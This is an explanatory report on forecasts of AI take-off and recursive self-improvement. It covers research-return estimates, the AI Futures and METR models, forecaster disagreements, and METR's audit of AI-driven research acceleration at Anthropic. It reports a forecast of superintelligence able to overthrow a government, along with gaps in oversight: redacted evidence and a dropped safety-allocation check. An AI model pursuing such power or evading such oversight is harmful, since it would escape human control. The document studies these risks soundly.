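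Their first estimate was 2.58, well inside the range where compute bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion. They then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its best model, because testing an idea for a large model may require a large experiment. This change lowered the estimate to −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no economic sense, but the margin of error easily includes zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

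The estimates differ because they use different prices for computing. The price per calculation fell, and companies bought many more chips. But the size of the best models grew even faster than that price fell, so the price of computing for a full-sized experiment rose faster than wages.

The data are too weak to show which estimate is right. The headcounts include sales and operations staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. The data on research compute are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu had a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. This in effect assumes that the number of full-sized experiments never changed. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second regression, so part of that regression's very close fit comes from how they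 built the data.

Which of the two estimates to use depends largely on whether small experiments predict what works in large models. Researchers already extrapolate from very small models in some cases, and AI might get better at it. More efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, but a company that uses all its training chips for every new model can still run only as many full-sized experiments as before.

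### Published estimates of r

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the rate at which software has improved by the rate at which research labour has grown. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, puts efficiency gains at about 2.5-fold a year and growth in research staff at about 2.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale the rates are 0.92 and 0.86, so r is 1.07.

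The other main estimates come from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Davidson and Houlden, Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, and an earlier Forethought paper by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson.

| Source | Evidence | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
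| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Doubling times in several areas | None | 1–4 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, so Chan and colleagues conclude that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an explosion. But most of the ranges extend below 1, and two of the estimates are for the same field, vision. Ho and Whitfill, who produced the highest central estimate, describe the data and assumptions behind the whole debate as shakier than most people realise.

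The most serious problem is that computing power grew enormously while researchers were making these software gains. Some of the gains may have depended on that growth, so r could be lower once the stock of chips stops growing. Tadepalli cites a study in which researchers retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations. The study accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only a gain of about 2.6-fold was independent of scale. That is roughly 9% a year, and dividing it by the growth in staff gives an r of about 0.1. This estimate is probably too low, because a method that works only at large scale is still useful to a company that already has the chips.

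The true value could also be higher than estimated, because most estimates cover only the main training run and miss later improvements, such as further training and better tools. Ho and Whitfill measure labour by counting the people who have published papers in a field, which gives the wrong growth rate if useful ideas come from a neighbouring field growing at a different pace. Economists have also tested equations of this kind mainly on industries where productivity rises by a few per cent a year, whereas an explosion would involve growth many times faster.

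### More researchers or better ones

The basic model treats a doubling of software as a doubling of the research workforce. Ord therefore says that it describes an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, and that nobody has yet properly modelled an intelligence explosion. In this kind of model, enough weak researchers can always replace a brilliant one. To illustrate the problem, Tadepalli notes that the model implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

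Tadepalli's alternative divides AI research into many tasks and distinguishes capability, the share of those tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work AI produces on them with a given amount of computing. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI needs less computing for its own tasks, but research is still held up by the tasks that people must do. Improving capability alone means the company has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more tasks.

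Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from the length of tasks that AI can complete. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures this length as a model's time horizon. A model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli uses the mix of task lengths in METR's tests to calculate that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Slightly under half of the growth in time horizons came from software, and only that part counts when the stock of chips is fixed.

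The calculation gives a capability return of 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22, and an efficiency return of 1.07. Both have to exceed 1. In 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of cases, only the capability return did in 37%, only the efficiency return did in 7%, and neither did in 7%.

Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, since it reflects the choice of ranges. The more useful result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two inputs in 80% of the simulations. In this model, the falling cost of running AI at a fixed standard matters more than progress in the tasks AI can do, which gets most of the public attention. Existing estimates also disagree most about efficiency, by a factor of ten or more. Lowering the central efficiency estimate by only 7% would bring the return below 1 and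 change the answer, and the estimate could easily be wrong by that much.

The model has large gaps. It includes the chips that run AI researchers but not the chips those researchers need for experiments, so it leaves out the compute bottleneck. It also assumes that people always do some of the tasks, so it can't describe fully automated research. Tadepalli would count superhuman research taste as an efficiency gain on one task, while the AI Futures Project treats it as a major source of acceleration.

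### Data and hardware

AI research also needs training data. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to sustain even today's rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers have partly got around this by letting models attempt problems and learn from automatic checks of the answers. Much of AI research suits this method, since an AI can change a training program, run it and measure the result. Biology suits it less well because answers often require slow, expensive laboratory work. Software progress could therefore be very fast by AI researchers' measures while some other abilities lag behind. TED-AI and superintelligence, which are not limited to AI research, could then arrive much later than a SAR.

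The assumption of a fixed stock of chips could also be wrong, which would make progress faster. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, consider two further feedback loops, in which AI designs better chips and helps manufacture more of them. Both would ease the compute bottleneck, but they work more slowly than the software loop because companies have to build factories and equipment. If software progress stalled for lack of experiments, take-off could pause and then resume years later as new chips arrived.

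Chan and colleagues also report a 2026 analysis by Davidson and three economists that combines the software and hardware loops. Its equations allow an explosion even when some tasks are hard to automate, provided that AI takes over the rest quickly enough in both software and hardware research. Nobody yet has data on which tasks will be automated last or how much they would slow everything else down.

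## What do current forecasts say about the years after human-level AI?

Growth equations produce forecasts only when someone supplies milestones, starting values and probabilities. Few people have done this for take-off, and most of the numbers people quote in arguments about it are arrival dates for different events. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six things that people may mean by AI timelines, including the time until AI takes over AI research, until some effect on the physical world, and until human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

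Forecasts that give a length for take-off can cover different periods. Bostrom counted from human-level AI to superintelligence. In a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Davidson counted from AI that is below human level but already hugely important to human-level AI, and thought the bigger disagreement was about this period. Davidson's take-off ends where Bostrom's begins, so a forecaster could expect one to last ten years and the other ten weeks.

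### The forecast behind "AI 2027"

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) contains the calculation behind the one-year take-off in *AI 2027*. It starts from a superhuman coder, a stricter milestone than an AC. To reach it, a company must be able to use 5% of its chips to run 30 times as many AI coders as it has human researchers, each finishing tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best programmer. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that this AI would arrive in March 2027 and that the computing power used for training would not grow afterwards.

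They guessed how long human researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI, and how much AI would multiply the speed of software progress at each milestone. They ran simulations in which the multiplier rose gradually between milestones.

| Milestone | Median date | Time to the next milestone with humans alone | Speed-up from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | 4 years | 5 times |
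| SAR | July 2027 | 19 years | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 95 years | 250 times |
| Superintelligence | April 2028 | | 2,000 times |

The gap in ability between a superintelligent AI researcher and a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is defined as twice the gap between a SAR and the median human researcher. Progressing from a SAR to a superintelligent AI researcher would take humans alone 19 years, but it would take less than four months if AI's speed-up of research rises steadily from 25 times to 250 times.

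The forecast is very uncertain. For the last step, the 80% interval for how long humans would take on their own runs from 2.4 years to a million years. The interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100, which allows for a take-off of three months or seventy years. Kokotajlo and Lifland added a note that the forecast depends heavily on intuitive judgement.

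Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) chose the date in the title of *AI 2027* as the single most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

### How the AI Futures Model works

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced this calculation with the AI Futures Model, which covers the period from the present day to superintelligence and lets the supply of chips keep growing. It tracks effective compute, the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. The group runs the model many times with different parameter values to get a range of outcomes.

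The first stage ends with an automated coder (AC). In the original version, the forecaster extends METR's trend in time horizons until the horizon seems long enough to automate coding. The model then adjusts the date because growth in chips, money and staff may slow, and because AI already speeds up some research. Doublings of the time horizon may also get easier, since an AI that outperformed people on tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon.

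The second stage, from an AC to a SAR, automates research taste. This stage is short if the AC's taste is already good, if taste improves quickly, or if a shortage of chips for experiments cancels out little of the benefit of fast coding.

In the third stage AI does all the research, and its taste feeds back on itself. An AI with better taste gets more out of each experiment, which helps it produce a successor with better taste still. The group measures this feedback with a ratio, b: the time AI takes to double its contribution to research speed, divided by the time the previous doubling took. It leaves extra chips and better coding out of the ratio. When b is below 1, progress accelerates through taste alone. Three estimates determine b:

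- how much more a top researcher gets from an experiment than a median one
- how quickly AI's taste improves as effective compute grows
- how quickly new ideas get harder to find

The 2025 forecast implied a b of about 0.7. With Lifland's values, the new model's median b is 1.2, so each doubling would take 20% longer than the last. Most of the change came from the second estimate, which the group now based on how quickly AI had passed through the human range on various past measures. But b was below 1 in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% it was at least as favourable to acceleration as in the 2025 forecast. Even if b is above 1, new chips can still allow AI to reach superintelligence, but more slowly.

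Lifland forecast a somewhat faster take-off than the model did, mainly because the model leaves out AI's help in designing and making chips. The model gave a 26% chance of getting from an AC to superintelligence in under a year and a 43% chance of doing so in under three years, while Lifland gave 30% and 60%. Kokotajlo trusted the model less on take-off than on arrival dates, and thought disputes about how to model take-off mattered more at this stage than better parameter estimates.

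### METR's eight parameters

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa published a model with eight in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. Kwa objected that the larger model depended far too much on how time horizons grow. A single parameter, which controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, could move the forecast date for the AC from 2028 to 2049.

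For example, suppose the time horizon doubles in four months. If every later doubling also takes four months, the horizon is about a thousand times as long after 40 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite in the same 40 months. Yet the first three doublings take 12 months in the first case and just under 11 in the second, a difference that noisy test results could easily hide.

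Kwa's model doesn't use time horizons at all. Software efficiency, S, grows according to

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. α and ζ measure how strongly progress responds to labour and to computing power, and β measures how much harder further improvement gets. People do only the tasks that AI cannot, so if AI can do half of all tasks, each person has twice as much time for the rest, and if it can do 99%, each person has 100 times as much. But in the middle of Kwa's ranges α is about 0.2, so 100 times the effective labour makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, and growth in computing power contributes more.

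As effective compute grows, the automated fraction, f, follows an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% without reaching it. Getting from 50% to 73% automation takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute, depending on the parameter values. The range is wide because nobody has measured this relationship well.

In Kwa's model, the median simulation passes 99% automation of AI research in 2032. By 2035, most simulations produce 300 to 3,000 times today's research output, without complete automation or superhuman research taste. The case for very large changes in the 2030s therefore depends less on the AI Futures Model's third stage. Kwa's model forecasts when AI research will be almost fully automated, but it doesn't forecast how long take-off will last. Kwa notes that take-off could be faster than the model predicts if superhuman taste makes research far more efficient.

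### Four forecasts in eleven months

The AI Futures Project's arrival dates changed much more than its estimates of the length of take-off, at least until November 2026.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median for the AC | Lifland's median for the AC | Length of take-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | 2032 | Lifland: 60% chance of under three years from AC to superintelligence |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Almost unchanged |
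| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Model's take-off somewhat slower |
| November 2026 | SAR likely in 2027 | SAR likely in 2027 | Apparently shorter |

In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*) moved their forecasts for the AC earlier because time horizons were growing faster than they had expected. They cut their estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon that an AC would need from three years to one, after seeing what Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could do. Their medians for TED-AI moved about a year and a half earlier, roughly as much as their medians for the AC, so they mostly expected the same take-off to start sooner rather than a faster one.

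By August the group shared Kwa's worry about time horizons. Lifland and colleagues added two other ways to estimate when an AC would arrive. One used AI companies' revenue, and the other, which they preferred, used coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The simple version assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an AC at 20. Uplift minus one therefore had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. If uplift had been only 1.2, the same calculation would give 33 months. In the full model the doublings speed up, so the AC arrives earlier.

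All three methods gave similar dates, which made the AI Futures Project somewhat more confident. This agreement is fairly weak evidence, because the same people guessed the inputs to all three. The group acknowledged that it might have unconsciously favoured values that fitted its existing views.

The August version also simulates the training run that a company needs before it can benefit from better software. This made very fast take-offs less likely, for the reason Ord gives about generation time. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, further adjusted the results by imposing a minimum of six months from AC to TED-AI in a quarter of the simulations, to allow for delays that nobody had modelled. In many of them Halstead also imposed a maximum of two, five or ten years, because AI would eventually speed up chip production. The group's forecasts now explicitly assume that development goes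 as fast as is technically feasible. Some members had already been assuming this, but the group's supplementary notes implied an allowance for slowdowns, so the August dates may not be strictly comparable with December's.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) uses the group's earlier estimate that take-off from an AC to TED-AI would last 1.5 years at full speed. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that TED-AI does research ten times as fast as an AC with the same chips. If quadrupling the chips used for research doubles research speed, the first half of the capability gain on Gan's scale takes about 15 months and the second half about three.

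In November, after METR assessed how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast dates much earlier. They calculated that AI had made overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months before, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They all now thought a SAR would probably arrive in 2027 unless AI development was deliberately and substantially slowed, and they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

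They compared several methods. Extending recent trends in research taste gave a SAR in July or September 2027, and extending staff reports of labour uplift gave mid-2028. When they kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, the median was February 2027, three months away. The median moved later when they also required the simulations to match a smaller speed-up in May. Forecasts made this way come entirely from simulations that the group had considered improbable, and they could not establish why the model had been wrong. Several of the other methods also used data from Anthropic, so they would all be affected if that data gave a misleading picture of the company.

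The November odds also seem to imply a shorter take-off. Suppose one author gave a 70% chance of a SAR by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance of TED-AI by the same date. TED-AI would then follow by the end of 2027 in five out of seven cases where a SAR arrived by that date, leaving only months between them.

### Patel's change of mind and Erdil's doubts

Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel's main evidence is that in two years AI went from struggling with school math competitions to solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous open questions.

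One objection is that AI has mostly solved problems that people had already stated clearly, and has done little to find new questions or build new theories. Patel accepts much of this but thinks it matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want understanding, whereas an AI company mainly wants a method that trains a better model, even if nobody understands why it works. An AI that tirelessly combined known ideas and tested them could find many such methods. This argument makes a SAR more plausible, but it doesn't establish how much a SAR would speed up progress, which depends on the cost of experiments and how quickly ideas run out.

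Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagrees with Patel and Kokotajlo mainly on that last point. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil described the disputed outcome as a software intelligence explosion that improves AI by many orders of magnitude and fits perhaps ten years of progress into six months. He gave it a 10–20% chance over the next three years and thought the evidence was too weak for a higher estimate. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Patel summarized Erdil's view as about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029.

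Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but Erdil expects rapid progress before then. Erdil expects that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that a 20% chance was high enough to require a serious plan.

Paul Christiano, who argued for a slow take-off in 2018, is now closer to Kokotajlo. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes a summary of Christiano's view that if nobody slows down, there is a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

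### When institutions set the pace

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed at which people and organisations change will limit how fast AI transforms society. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Kapoor and Narayanan compared AI with electricity and the internet, and described even such transformative technologies as "normal".

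Kapoor and colleagues give medicine as one example. AI might design new drugs very quickly, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the need to check safety. They think this delay could change, and ask whether computer simulation could replace some testing and how regulators could work faster while still serving their purpose. The pace of change would then depend partly on political decisions, which a model of AI research doesn't include.

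Kapoor and colleagues extend their doubts to AI research itself. They see a "growing chasm" between open-ended tasks and tasks whose answers a computer can check. When they had leading AI agents conduct open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. This is direct evidence against a SAR already existing, but weaker evidence about 2027, since models change quickly and a company could make useful discoveries with agents that write bad papers. They plan to repeat the test with newer models.

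### The forecasts on one scale

| Forecast | From | To | Time or deadline | Probability | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence | About 1 year | Median | Start in March 2027, fixed training compute |
| Lifland, for the AI Futures Project, December 2025 | AC | Superintelligence | Under 1 year; under 3 years | 30%; 60% | Unclear about slowdowns |
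| AI Futures Project, cited by Gan, November 2026 | AC | TED-AI | 1.5 years | Single estimate | Full speed |
| Kwa, for METR, February 2026 | Date of forecast | 99% of AI research automated | 2032 | Median | Assumed growth in chips and staff |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Date of forecast | SAR; TED-AI | End of 2027 | "Likely"; 35–65% | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Patel, November 2026 | Date of forecast | AI equal to the best experts in every field | By 2030 | Expected | |
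| Erdil, in Patel, November 2026 | Date of forecast | AI better than any human expert; full automation | Before 2029; 2040 | About 20%; median | |

Only the top three rows give a length for take-off, and all three come from the same group. The other rows give arrival dates. The table omits Kapoor and colleagues because they discuss what limits the pace of change but don't give a date.

Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about one parameter, how strongly better AI software feeds back into faster research. They give different probabilities to roughly the same event, so evidence on diminishing returns or compute bottlenecks should bring their estimates closer together. Kwa also disputes a parameter in the AI Futures Model, but this dispute mostly affects the predicted start of take-off.

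Patel's forecast of 2030 and Erdil's of 2040 differ partly because they use different definitions. Full automation presumably includes physical work, which would require many robots. AI could match every expert at desk work in 2030 and still be ten years away from running farms and building sites.

Kapoor and colleagues mainly forecast a different quantity. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates three claims that are often made together: AI will soon speed up its own development, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very shortly afterwards. Slow institutions are a strong reason to doubt the last claim. They are a weaker reason to doubt the first two, because a company can use a new model in its own research without waiting for hospitals, courts or customers to change. Patel (2026), in *Responding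 to objections to recursive self-improvement*, draws a similar distinction in reply to a reader who saw no such progress in their daily work with AI. Patel agrees that current models lack basic learning abilities and that this holds them back in ordinary jobs.

The same take-off could therefore be fast when measured by capability and slow when measured by economic output. Suppose AI went from an AC to superintelligence in one year, but regulation and slow construction spread the economic effects over the next ten. World output might then double over four years before it doubled in one, which would make the take-off slow by Christiano's test.

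## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

Forecasts of a fast take-off assume that AI will speed up the research that improves AI. It has started to do so, but how much is still an open question, and the answer depends on what people measure. Suppose AI lets a researcher write code eight times as fast and finish research three times as fast, because research also takes ideas and judgement. The company's models might still improve only one and a half times as fast, because they also need chips. Labour uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies the effective work of human researchers, is three in this example.

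### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most thorough public assessment concerns Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company invited METR to examine its internal data while preparing to sell shares to the public. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff studied data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models.

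METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that most of the team judged Anthropic to be improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This judgment applies to well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and gradable results. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that the team was not unanimous.

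The main public measure behind this judgement is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| AECI, other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
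| AECI, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |

Progress is now an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before, but the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate also depends on assumptions about how the difficulty of test tasks is distributed, and most of the alternatives METR tried fit the data about equally well. The low end of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration.

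METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later speed-up. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, in which case 1.9 could be the better guide to real ability.

METR could also see scores for models that Anthropic had not released, although it did not ask to use the models itself. These scores matter because the public record shows one large jump, at a model called Mythos, and apart from that jump could fit an unchanged trend. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding the newer internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made a lasting change of pace more plausible than a lucky result with a single model.

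METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Counting only 80% of the extra 0.9 gives a speed-up from AI alone of about 1.7, the same figure that Lifland and colleagues used when they revised their forecasts. This guess is much weaker than the benchmark estimate, because METR had no decisive evidence on AI's role and thought other causes had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, as EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) also reported. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up.

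Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR disclosed that the company redacted a majority of the evidence its team had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other companies how to go faster. His reason is believable, but readers can examine only the benchmark analysis, which is the part most open to doubt, and have to trust METR on the rest.

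METR also disclosed some problems with the process. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its chips between safety and capabilities work. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. METR added that companies might give it less access in future if it criticised their redactions.

The exact number matters because Anthropic's safety policy requires the company to recognise "dramatic" acceleration if AI is a plausible cause and progress is twice as fast as the company's best sustained pace before AI contributed much. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. The private version of the same report gave a central estimate just under 2 and said the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from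 automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates that a doubling implies a labour uplift of about ten for researchers. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence. The calculation has three steps, each with its own assumption.

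The first separates the two parts of effective compute, training compute and software efficiency. METR was confident that training compute had not started growing faster, so software must account for the whole acceleration. If a share s of earlier progress came from software, and overall progress is now p times as fast, then

pace of software progress = 1 + (p − 1)/s

With p = 2, software must improve 3 times as fast if s is a half, and 2.5 times as fast if s is two-thirds. Cotra gives the same range of 2.5 to 3, then widens it to between 2 and 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

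To account for the compute bottleneck, Cotra assumes the simple production function in which labour and experiment compute have equal weights. Labour uplift must then be the square of the software speed-up, which gives a range of 4 to 9.

The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, while the human workforce grows no faster than before. AI therefore has to contribute more every month to keep progress at its new pace. To account for several months of this, Cotra raises the estimate to about ten, but warns that the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

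Cotra is comparing each researcher to someone who lives through ten days for every day that passes outside, not to a team of ten, whose members would get in one another's way. On that reading, Anthropic probably could not have achieved the same speed-up no matter how many people it hired.

The result depends heavily on the starting figure. The table repeats the first two steps for other speed-ups that METR considered possible, with s between a half and two-thirds.

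| Overall progress | Software progress | Labour uplift, before allowing for harder ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times as fast | 1.5–1.6 times | 2.1–2.6 |
| 1.4 times | 1.6–1.8 times | 2.6–3.2 |
| 2 times | 2.5–3 times | 6.3–9 |
| 3 times | 4–5 times | 16–25 |

The equal weights matter just as much. In Thomas Kwa's forecasting model, which gives labour less weight, a 2.5-fold speed-up would require roughly 100 times as much labour. Nobody at Anthropic reports an increase close to that, so either labour has more weight than Kwa assumed or AI has accelerated progress by less than METR thinks.

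Cotra notes that a factor of ten is close to what Anthropic's employees estimate. In informal Slack polls in October, they estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. However, the polls are not reliable, so this agreement offers little reassurance.

### Code, completed tasks and staff surveys

Anthropic has also published a figure that does not depend on anyone's impressions. *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Kwa worked out what this would mean for research, but others at METR dispute the analysis.

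Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with coding. In the simplest model, labour uplift is then the square root of the increase in code, or 2.8. This estimate hardly depends on how easily extra code can replace other work, such as thinking about results.

| Elasticity between coding and other work (σ) | Coding speed per hour | Time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
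|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers who code faster will spend the saved time on other work. They would then produce eight times as much code only if AI had made coding enormously faster, which would free a great deal of time. If code is a good substitute, they will spend nearly all their time on it, so a much smaller gain in coding speed explains the same output. When code output has risen about eightfold, these two effects almost cancel out, so both cases imply a similar overall speed-up in research.

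But lines of code are a poor measure of useful work. In an earlier METR experiment, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Correcting for a middle value of 1.83 brings Kwa's estimate down to about 2. People also ask AI for programs they would never have bothered to write themselves, such as a tool that draws a diagram of a project's tasks. Kwa settled on an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone.

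Cotra's estimate is four times as high. Part of the difference may be real growth, since Kwa used data from the second quarter and Cotra was writing about October. But under Kwa's assumptions, a tenfold uplift would require 100 times as much code. Even if code output had doubled again to 16 times its old level, AI would also have to make the rest of researchers' work about six times as productive to reach tenfold.

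There is little sign that AI is as good at the rest of research as it is at coding. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) extended METR's tests to longer and more open-ended tasks. One task was to design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The code data therefore fit an overall speed-up of around 1.4 times better than a full doubling, although Anthropic's internal models may be better than the public ones that METR tested.

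In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed without help 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March. The rate varied from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

The completion rate of OpenAI's agents doubled in seven months, which is strong evidence that they are getting more useful, but the rate can't be converted into a speed-up of OpenAI's research as a whole. If agents did 46% of all research work without taking up any staff time, people would have only the other 54% to do, and the same staff could get through about 1.9 times as much. In March the equivalent figure would have been 1.3. But the 46% applies only to tasks of one length that staff chose to hand over. People still have to check the results and redo the failures,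 which lowers the real gain. Staff may also hand over harder tasks as models improve, so a completion rate can understate progress.

Companies and forecasters often resort to asking staff how much AI speeds up their work. Anthropic's employees gave a median estimate of 4x in March, before the average of 12x in October. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asked how the March question was worded and how long people spent answering it. The October polls were even less rigorous, because staff voted by clicking emoji.

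METR had already criticised an Anthropic staff survey that the company used in its February risk report. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, the questions were poorly framed, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic was using the survey to argue that its model could not automate research, so bad surveys can mislead in either direction. METR (2026) still considers surveys a useful supplement, because they are cheap to run and can be used to study questions that would otherwise be impossible to study. Their worst flaw is that people struggle to answer complicated questions about quantities.

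Controlled experiments would be better, but they are becoming harder to run. In METR's trial in early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about 20%. When METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR (2026) concluded that the people who benefited most were probably missing from the results, and that the data were only very weak evidence of how much the speed-up had grown. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once.

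### The acceleration of 2024

Progress can speed up a great deal without AI doing the research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% that October. At the time, AI could suggest short pieces of code but not carry out a project. In a comment on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, Matheus Popst argued that the acceleration came at least 18 months before AI gave researchers much help with coding.

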